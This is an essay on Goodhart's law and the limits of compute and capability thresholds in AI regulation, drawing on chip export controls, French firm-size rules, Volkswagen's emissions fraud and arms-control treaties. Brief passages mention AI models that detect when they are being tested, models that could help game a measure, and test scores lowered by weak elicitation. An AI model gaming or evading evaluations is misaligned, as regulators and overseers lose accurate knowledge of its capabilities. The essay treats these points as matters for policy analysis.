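# Goodhart's law and the use of compute and capability thresholds to regulate or pause AI

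## Goodhart's law and how it applies to regulatory thresholds

Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, list the extra duties that follow: the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The operation count is a proxy for danger, which is much harder to measure. Goodhart's law is the observation that such a proxy tends to stop working once somebody relies on it for control.

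A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something important but hard to measure. A threshold is the value of the proxy at which a rule begins to apply, and a trigger is the threshold together with the action that follows when a model crosses it. The European rule uses training compute as its proxy, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 such chips for a week to reach the European threshold, and more in practice because real training runs fall short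 of the rated speed.

A trigger can fail to catch a dangerous system (a miss) or catch a harmless one (a false alarm).

### Where the law comes from

Goodhart's law grew out of the failure of an equation by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. The Bank had asked him whether the public's demand for money was predictable. In 1970 he reported a fairly stable relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. It held for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (£M3), which also included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this as one argument for removing its direct limits on lending, since interest rates alone could then control money growth. It removed the limits in 1971, and within a couple of years the equation for broad money had broken down. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to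 the reform itself. Banks now competed for deposits by offering much higher interest, so much that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed.

He also noticed that money equations performed poorly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the one that failed worst was almost always the equation for whichever definition of money the central bank had adopted as its preferred indicator. For a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote": an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 discussion paper from the same bank, cites a similar result from later work by Andersen, in which targeted definitions of money behaved differently from untargeted ones in each country.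 Neither finding shows what caused the failures; in Britain, the lending reform and the new reliance on broad money came at the same time.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, stated a similar law in the same decade as Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that Campbell arguably came first. According to Campbell, the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more its use will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The claim about social processes goes further than Goodhart's law and implies that a rule based on compute could change how AI companies build their models as well as what they report.

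The best-known version came later, from writers on accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'*, reworded it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording suits exam results and league tables, where people try to score high. Goodhart's original suits regulation better, because a government that sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP is not asking anyone to aim for it. The government has observed that models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous, and it now relies on that regularity for control.

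### The chain from compute to risk

That regularity has several links. The first is between training compute and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as compute rises, and they call the fitted curves scaling laws. Each curve holds for a given model design and training method. When methods improve, the same compute produces a lower loss. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A regulator who counts only operations measures training compute but misses changes in algorithmic efficiency.

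Loss in turn only roughly predicts capability, meaning what the model can do. Loss is an average over a large amount of data, so a regulator can't tell from a lower loss whether the model has become better at finding software vulnerabilities or at writing verse. Developers also improve models after the main training run, through fine-tuning and similar methods. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be equivalent to as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning typically used around 1% of the main run's compute when they wrote in 2024. A developer can therefore make a model much more capable while adding very little to its compute count.

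How much risk a capability creates depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention the number of malicious actors and their ability and willingness to use AI, how widely people rely on the model, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. The same model is a greater risk in a country whose hospitals run unpatched software than in one whose hospitals keep their software up to date. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

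If each link in the chain is linear and has its own independent error, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations of the links. Three links with correlations of 0.9, which is very high for social measurement, therefore give an end-to-end correlation of only 0.73. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the last link well enough to estimate its correlation.

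A rule-maker can base a threshold on capability or risk instead of compute. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator must act, and a risk threshold is a stated limit on the acceptable probability and severity of harm. Both are more closely related than compute to the harm that regulation aims to prevent, but they are much harder to measure. A capability test also requires an existing model, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training starts.

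### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four mechanisms. They use "regulator" to mean anyone who steers a system. Their regulator cannot observe the true goal, so it relies on a metric and permits only states in which that metric reaches a cut-off. AI rules work in the opposite direction, imposing requirements on models above the cut-off and leaving those below it alone, but the same four mechanisms apply.

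*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a metric equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting high values of the metric also selects high values of the error. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. With a compute threshold, some models just above the line will be false alarms that got there through wasteful training on poor data, and some more efficiently trained models just below it will be misses. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of metric avoids this. Demski and Garrabrant call it the easiest form to beat, because someone who knows the size of the error can correct for it with Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible because the correction makes estimates right on average but still leaves some models on the wrong side of the line.

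*Extremal* Goodhart appears when the metric moves outside the range in which anyone has checked it. The assumed relationship between the metric and the goal may have been a simplification that was close enough for ordinary values, or the relationship may actually change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings no longer track damage. Similarly, when models begin to answer nearly every question on a test of dangerous capability, their scores stop rising even though their ability continues to grow. Compute thresholds have a related problem because their drafters worked from the models of one period, but the rules also apply to models built by methods the drafters had not seen. Demski and Garrabrant compare extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and consider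 it harder to anticipate than noise because the change can be abrupt.

In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Similarly, if someone uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills, building enough of them slows the wind and makes the map inaccurate. Often the metric and the goal had moved together because they shared a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study of what happens when a model optimises hard against a learned score, gives the example of answer length. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Compute and capability plausibly share a cause too, since rich laboratories have both the biggest clusters and many of the best researchers. A compute cap, which limits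 how much compute developers may use, leaves those researchers in place, so capability may fall by less than the old correlation suggested. Tests can have a similar problem. If a company trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens, the test score will drop, but if a determined user can still extract the knowledge, the danger has fallen much less than the score.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. They may exploit a selection rule they know about, or the rule may itself give them a motive to move the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant connect the latter case with the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A threshold that triggers burdensome duties similarly gives developers a reason to keep their measurements low, so they look for sources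 of capability that the measure leaves out and invest in those. Gao and his co-authors did not expect their experiments to capture this mechanism, because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be able to, in which case the model being tested could help game the measure.

### Loose, outdated or gamed

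A dangerous model may fall below a regulatory threshold for any of three reasons. The measure may have been a poor proxy for danger from the start. The technology may have improved, so that the permitted amount of compute now produces a more capable model. Or the developer may have arranged for the model to measure below the threshold. People tend to call all three Goodhart's law, but they need different remedies. If the proxy was poor, the regulator needs to replace it or add a second check. If the technology has improved, the regulator needs a new threshold. If developers are gaming the measure, a new threshold achieves little because they will aim just below it, so the regulator has to change what counts towards the measure or who does the counting.

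Two counterfactuals help to tell the causes apart. If the failure would have happened even with unchanged methods and nobody aware of the rule, the proxy was only loosely tied to what it was meant to measure. If it would have happened only with better methods, but still without the developer knowing about the rule, the cause was technical progress. The failure counts as gaming only if it would not have happened had the developer not known where the threshold was.

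The four mechanisms do not correspond one-to-one with the three causes. Noise is looseness and adversarial behaviour is gaming, but an extremal failure can be either a change in technology or a looseness that went unnoticed because no model had yet reached the range where it showed. The regulator may itself bring about a causal failure. For example, the Bank relied on Goodhart's equation to justify a reform, and the reform changed the behaviour the equation was based on. Critics disputed this diagnosis and blamed lax monetary policy. One piece of evidence for Goodhart's account is that the equation for narrow money kept working through the same years, and the banks had been competing through instruments such as certificates of deposit, which counted only towards broad money. AI regulators could make a similar comparison by tracking a measure of capability that triggers no duty and checking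 whether it diverges from the one in the rule.

### What the mathematics adds

Let M be the measured value, G the goal (here, true danger) and ξ the error, with M = G + ξ. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and the same variance. Nothing then distinguishes the two terms statistically, so for any observed M each of them accounts, on average, for half:

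E(G | M = m) = m / 2

If the variances are unequal, the expected danger is the reading multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) instead of by one half. For example, if the variance of danger is four times the variance of the error, a reading of 10 implies an expected danger of 8.

Suppose both variances equal 1, and a regulator worried about models with a true danger above 2 sets the threshold at a measured danger of 2. A model that measures exactly 2 has an expected true danger of 1, and there is only about an 8% chance that its true danger exceeds 2. A model whose true danger is exactly 2 has an even chance of measuring below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

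Normal errors are mild in one respect: a higher reading still means more expected danger, without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this depends on the tails of the distributions, that is, on how often extreme values occur. Under a normal distribution they are vanishingly rare. Under a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law, they are uncommon but not negligible, and an enormous reading is then more likely to come from an enormous error than from an enormous goal. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the two authors find that M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent and distinguish four outcomes as the selected values of M rise:

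- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays positively correlated with the goal, and the expected goal climbs to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but the expected goal still climbs to its maximum.
- Weak: the expected goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum.
- Strong: the expected goal falls to its minimum.

The benign case arises when the goal and the error are both normally distributed. If they are independent and each has variance 1, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among readings above m shrinks roughly as √2/m. The proxy therefore becomes worse at ranking the most extreme models, even though their average danger keeps rising. The weak case arises when the goal is light-tailed and the error is independent and heavy-tailed. For the strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal.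 The expected goal then shrinks as 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means the error has a lighter tail. With b = 3, a tenfold rise in the reading cuts the expected goal a hundredfold. Oddly, the expected goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The example proves that the strong case is possible, but it assumes the harmful dependence and doesn't estimate how often such dependence occurs.

Nobody knows which case describes compute or any given capability test, because measuring a proxy's error requires measuring the goal itself. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, because developers cannot locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. Their argument concerns the objectives that developers train models on, and it treats the strong case as the plausible default, which the theorems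 do not establish. Regulators nevertheless face a similar problem, because data from models below a threshold cannot show where above it the proxy will fail.

### A developer facing a line

All these results apply to someone who selects high values of the measure. A regulated developer instead wants high capability and a low reading, which in the notation above means keeping G high and looking for the most negative ξ available.

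In a simple model of the incentive, a developer chooses an amount of measured compute C and a level of algorithmic efficiency e, both of which cost money. Capability rises with effective compute, C × e. Crossing the threshold T adds a cost D, made up of tests, paperwork and delay. The threshold doesn't affect a developer who would have stayed well below T anyway. A developer who wants to go far beyond T pays D, because it can't afford the efficiency gains needed to reach the same capability while staying below T. For developers in between, the cheapest option is to stop just short of T and spend the savings on efficiency. This produces bunching, an unusual cluster of regulated parties just on the less regulated side of a threshold. The range of developers who stop short widens as D grows, so a threshold that triggers a pause should distort behaviour more than one that only requires paperwork.

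A threshold of 10^26 FLOP can exempt a model that is more capable than one it covers. Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at an efficiency of 1, which gives 2 × 10^26 of effective compute. Another uses 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP at an efficiency of 2.3, which gives 2.07 × 10^26. The second model has slightly more effective compute, but it falls below the threshold because it used 55% less measured compute. The regulator could not tell from its records whether methods had simply improved by a factor of 2.3 since the base year or the developer had gamed the rule by paying for the improvement in order to escape the duties.

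Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly hard to circumvent because a developer who uses less of it will generally also reduce capability and risk. They class efficiency gains as gradual technical progress rather than active evasion. Their first claim holds if methods stay fixed, and compute is expensive enough that developers would pursue efficiency without any law. How much a threshold adds to that motive depends on D and on how quickly extra spending improves efficiency.

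Proxies differ greatly in how much effort it takes to separate the measure from the goal. To halve measured compute without losing capability, a developer has to do real research. But a developer may be able to lower a capability test score just by putting less effort into elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance. The model then appears less dangerous even though its capabilities haven't changed.

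## How firms and states have responded to other numerical limits

Governments have set numerical limits on computer chips, company payrolls, car exhaust, nuclear missiles and refrigerants. The responses of firms and states ranged from redesigning a product to fraud, and one of the limits largely achieved its aim.

### American limits on chip exports

In October 2022 the United States tried to stop China from acquiring the chips that companies use to train advanced AI models, because it expected those models to improve Chinese weapons and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, had to describe those chips in numbers that an exporter could check. According to *New export controls on semiconductor and advanced computing related items to China*, an analysis by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the rule covered a chip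 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also met one of four performance criteria. The rate of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The main performance criterion was a score of at least 4,800, which an exporter calculates by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The rule applied only to chips that met both the data exchange and performance conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by falling short on either.

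Within about a month, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had announced the A800, which had the same processing speed as its restricted A100 but a slower link. It later slowed the link on the newer H100 and sold the result as the H800. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted from October 2022 |
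| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |

The H800's slower link was a minor drawback. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

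BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023 after learning that chips outside it offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The agency dropped link speed from the test, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence (National Law Review, 2023). BIS also added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this addition, BIS explained, buyers could have assembled the same computing power from more, smaller chips. A chip scoring 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Exporters could sell chips in a lower tier to China after notifying the agency. That tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The new test covered the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

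Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of about 2.9. Both its score and its density were just below the thresholds for the lower tier. Nvidia had to give up far more processing performance to avoid the rule than it had before, since the H20 had only 15% of the H100's score, whereas the H800 had kept all of it. But Nvidia restored the link speed to 900 gigabytes per second, which the rule no longer limited, and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can produce answers, so the H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its score. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed.

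BIS (2026) relaxed its policy in January 2026, replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That made Nvidia's H200 eligible, although its score is more than six times the H20's. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China of half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred, but The Indian Express' *Nvidia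 stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips.

Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips they could not buy. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned of this, and BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited this, though the text did not expressly mention rented computing. A rule that explicitly covers it took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

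The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives a company based in China or certain other countries access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the total can include several data centres if they share workloads. The limit equals about 750 H100s, by a calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. A company that used this allowance for a year at 40% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25.

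### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. It must then set up a works council, offer profit-sharing and, if it wants to dismiss ten or more people at once, draw up a plan to help them. To protect workers without overloading small businesses, the laws use headcount as a proxy for a firm's ability to bear the cost, but many firms stop growing at 49 employees.

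*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the cluster of firms just below 50 employees to estimate how much the rules cost. In its economic model, better managers run larger firms. Without the rules, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases, following a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic). The rules act like a tax on labour that starts at 50 employees, so managers whose firms would otherwise be slightly over the limit stop at 49, while those with much larger firms pay the tax and hire somewhat fewer people.

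Records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 fit this pattern. There are too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above, and larger firms follow a line parallel to the original one but lower. From the size of the bulge and the drop in the line, the researchers estimated that the rules act like a tax of 2.3% on labour costs. They estimated that the total loss was 3.4% of GDP, and that it would be 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The loss is larger because French wages do not fall easily, so some of the burden turns into unemployment. These totals depend much more on the economic model than the bulge does, and they leave out whatever workers gain from the protections.

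Bunching like this is good evidence that firms are responding to a threshold, because few other explanations predict a cluster at exactly 49. It doesn't show how they responded. A firm may turn down business, split in two, hire temporary staff or misreport its size. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), in a study for the French statistics office, found that the cluster was much smaller in payroll declarations than in tax records, so some of it probably reflects how firms reported their size rather than how many people they employed.

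Products can also cluster just below a limit because the regulator set the limit to include existing ones. AMD's MI325X chip has a processing score of about 20,900, just under the American limit of 21,000. But AMD launched the chip in 2024, more than a year before BIS set that limit, and BIS names it as an example of the chips it meant to make eligible. The H20 is much better evidence of gaming because it came after the limit it narrowly avoids.

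In 2019, France changed its rules so that many of the duties apply only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five consecutive years. This reduces the penalty for hiring a fiftieth worker during a good year, though a firm that expects to stay large still has a reason to stop at 49.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. In the United States, Volkswagen's diesel cars could emit at most 0.07 grams of these per mile. Regulators checked this in a laboratory by running each car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road. Some AI models can also tell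 when someone is testing them.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the technology to comply existed. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars worldwide contained software that lowered emissions during laboratory tests.

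Fraud explains only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Franco, Posada and colleagues (2014), in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars*, found that modern diesels driven on roads in Europe and the United States emitted on average about seven times the European limit. The European laboratory cycle was much gentler than ordinary driving, so a manufacturer could tune an engine to pass the test without having the car detect it. In 2017 the European Union added a road test with portable instruments. It initially allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later lowered that allowance.

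### Missile launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit offensive nuclear weapons in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). They wanted to slow the growth of their arsenals, so they limited the number of launchers, meaning missile silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. Each side could count the other's launchers using satellites. The agreement limited the United States to 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union to about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines.

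The SALT I Interim Agreement placed no limit on warheads, and a single missile could carry several, each aimed at a different target. The United States eventually deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, and 31 submarines with 16 Poseidon missiles each. A Poseidon typically carried about ten warheads, so these 1,046 launchers could deliver roughly 6,600. The Soviet Union began to deploy multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s.

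The first Minuteman III entered service in 1970, two years before SALT I, so the agreement did not cause this change. American planners wanted multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The negotiators knew about the technology but did not limit it. Once the agreement froze the number of launchers, adding warheads became the obvious way to expand an arsenal. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited multiple-warhead missiles, but the US Senate never approved it. START I, signed in 1991, capped each side at 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules, with on-site inspections. It took effect in 1994, 22 years after SALT I.

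### Ozone and the chemicals that replaced CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most spray cans. High in the atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited five CFCs and three related gases called halons. It gives each chemical a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, with the common chemical CFC-11 set at 1. A country's consumption of each group of chemicals is then

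consumption = Σ weight × (production + imports − exports)

so a factory gains nothing by switching from one listed chemical to another that does the same damage per weighted tonne.

The Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the scientific evidence grew more alarming, governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for every member, without a new round of ratification. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a United Nations report, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

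Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so have an ozone weight of zero. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, the common refrigerant HFC-134a warms the climate roughly 1,400 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The CFCs they replaced were even stronger greenhouse gases, so the switch helped both the ozone layer and the climate, but growing use of HFCs threatened to undo some of the benefit. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added HFCs to the treaty, and most developed countries must cut them by 85% by 2036. Adding chemicals requires an amendment that each country ratifies, which is slower than tightening an existing limit.

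Some producers did cheat. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found from air samples that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 25% after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

### Why some limits held

The ozone treaty's measure was close to the harm it aimed to prevent, since a weighted tonne of CFCs does a fairly predictable amount of damage. Satellites provided an accurate, independent count of launchers, but that count was a much looser proxy for destructive power because one launcher might carry one warhead or ten. In Volkswagen's case, the regulator measured the pollutant itself, nitrogen oxides, but the company knew exactly when the regulator was measuring. A limit needs both a measure close to the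 harm and a measurement process that the regulated party can't control.

How much a firm must give up to avoid a limit also matters. Nvidia lost very little by slowing the links between chips on the A800 and H800. The revised 2023 limits were still imperfect, but to get the H20 under them, Nvidia had to give up most of the H100's processing speed, which the government wanted to restrict.

Substitutes can also help a limit work if they provide the same benefit without the harm. Chemical companies accepted the end of CFCs partly because they could sell replacements, such as HFCs, that did not destroy ozone. HFCs do contribute to global warming, however, which the Montreal Protocol did not originally cover. A substitute weakens a limit when it carries the same harm, as Nvidia's A800 chip did by giving Chinese developers nearly the same training ability as the chip it replaced.

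Whether a regulator acts quickly enough depends on how fast the regulated party can adapt. BIS rewrote its chip rule in a year, which is fast for a government, but Nvidia had needed only about a month to announce the A800. BIS took at least three years after the first warning about rented computing to issue an explicit rule. Countries could tighten the ozone treaty's existing limits quickly because they had agreed on the procedure in advance, whereas the superpowers had to negotiate a new treaty to count warheads.

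These five well-known cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and limits that failed are more likely to become well known than limits that worked.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The ozone case is the most encouraging of the five and probably the least like AI. Chemists could replace CFCs with chlorine-free refrigerants because the chlorine, which damaged the ozone layer, was not needed for cooling. A model's ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so developers may be unable to remove the harmful use without losing the useful one.

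Ozone damage builds up with each tonne of chemicals emitted. A few illegal factories delay recovery, but the Montreal Protocol can still succeed. A single dangerous AI model that a threshold misses might cause serious harm, so a high rate of compliance is less reassuring for AI than for ozone.

Bunching will be harder to detect among AI developers. The French study had records for a whole economy, enough to estimate how many firms of each size there would have been without the rule. Only a few companies train the largest models, and they release few each year. Three models just below a threshold could reflect avoidance, similar budgets or chance. Investigators would instead have to check when a developer chose its training plan and whether it changed the plan after learning of the rule.

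The chip controls are the closest technological match to compute thresholds for AI, but they regulate a physical product that a buyer can test and whose specifications the manufacturer publishes. A regulator cannot measure training compute from a finished model in the same way, and usually depends on the developer's records.

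## Deciding what crossing the threshold should set off

The designer of a trigger has to choose the measure and the action together, because a measure that is accurate enough for deciding which developers must file a report can be far too crude for deciding which training runs a government should stop. The same errors occur in both cases, but a needless report takes up some of a developer's staff time, while a needless halt can leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

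### Five actions, from a notice to a halt

The table lists the main actions that a threshold can set off, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Action | Cost if the model is harmless | Effect if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | Staff time | The regulator knows the model exists |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Specialists, computing time, some delay | The developer may discover the danger |
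| Add safeguards | Engineering work, worse service for some users | Theft and misuse become harder |
| Restrict release | Lost sales, and lost benefits to the public | Fewer people can misuse the model |
| Halt training | Idle chips, lost ground to competitors | The model gains no further abilities |

Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and more provisional the action it triggers should be. They also think stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, so that fewer developers face them. They would have compute alone trigger a few precautions, such as stronger security during a large training run, but a developer could drop these if tests later show the model is harmless. The security has to be in place before the test results arrive, because a thief may copy the model before then.

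Regulators in other fields already use simple numbers to trigger an investigation without deciding its outcome in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the ecological risk in depth. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create.

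The earlier a halt has to come, the harder it is to base it on a good measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a government can't easily require an action before anyone can measure the quantity that triggers it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but prefers compute because people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release. A rule that blocks a training run before it starts therefore has to rely on compute or something equally crude. Developers can test unfinished versions during the run, but those tests may not reveal abilities the model gains later.

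### Compute to filter, capabilities to decide

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) assigns a different use to each kind of threshold. Compute thresholds identify models that deserve closer attention and perhaps some precautions. Capability thresholds determine when a developer must add safeguards before continuing or, if it needs to act fast, pause. Risk thresholds help companies and regulators decide where to set capability thresholds.

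They would not use compute to decide whether a developer may train or release a model, because it is too crude a proxy for risk. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis, and other industries use them. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

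To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a company first states how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model could lead to harm and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Suppose a government will let a model raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most 1 in 1,000, and its analysts believe that five groups attempt one each year. The model could then raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 5,000 without exceeding the limit, and the capability threshold would be the ability to give that much help. If there are really 50 groups, the same threshold allows about ten times the accepted risk.

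Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds because these refer directly to harm to society, which can help keep companies' decisions in line with what the public would accept. Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that it can avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting a worse one. And the company has to say what risk it will accept before it has a finished model to sell. Koessler and colleagues criticise companies for mostly asking whether an ability could cause great harm and seldom asking how likely that is, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

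They concede that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst ones may be rare or of a kind nobody has imagined. Developers know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence on potential attackers. Companies also have a motive to produce low estimates, which the uncertainty makes easy to defend, so risk thresholds can be gamed too. As one remedy, they suggest splitting an attack into steps, such as acquiring and releasing a pathogen, and asking separate assessors to estimate each step. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Even so, a capability threshold based on a bad risk estimate has the same error, which is harder to see once the company has turned the estimate into a list of abilities.

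Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues similarly describe a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025). They want capability tests to supplement the threshold but not replace it, because tests are expensive and lack common standards, so two evaluators may disagree about the same model. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach, since a developer whose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

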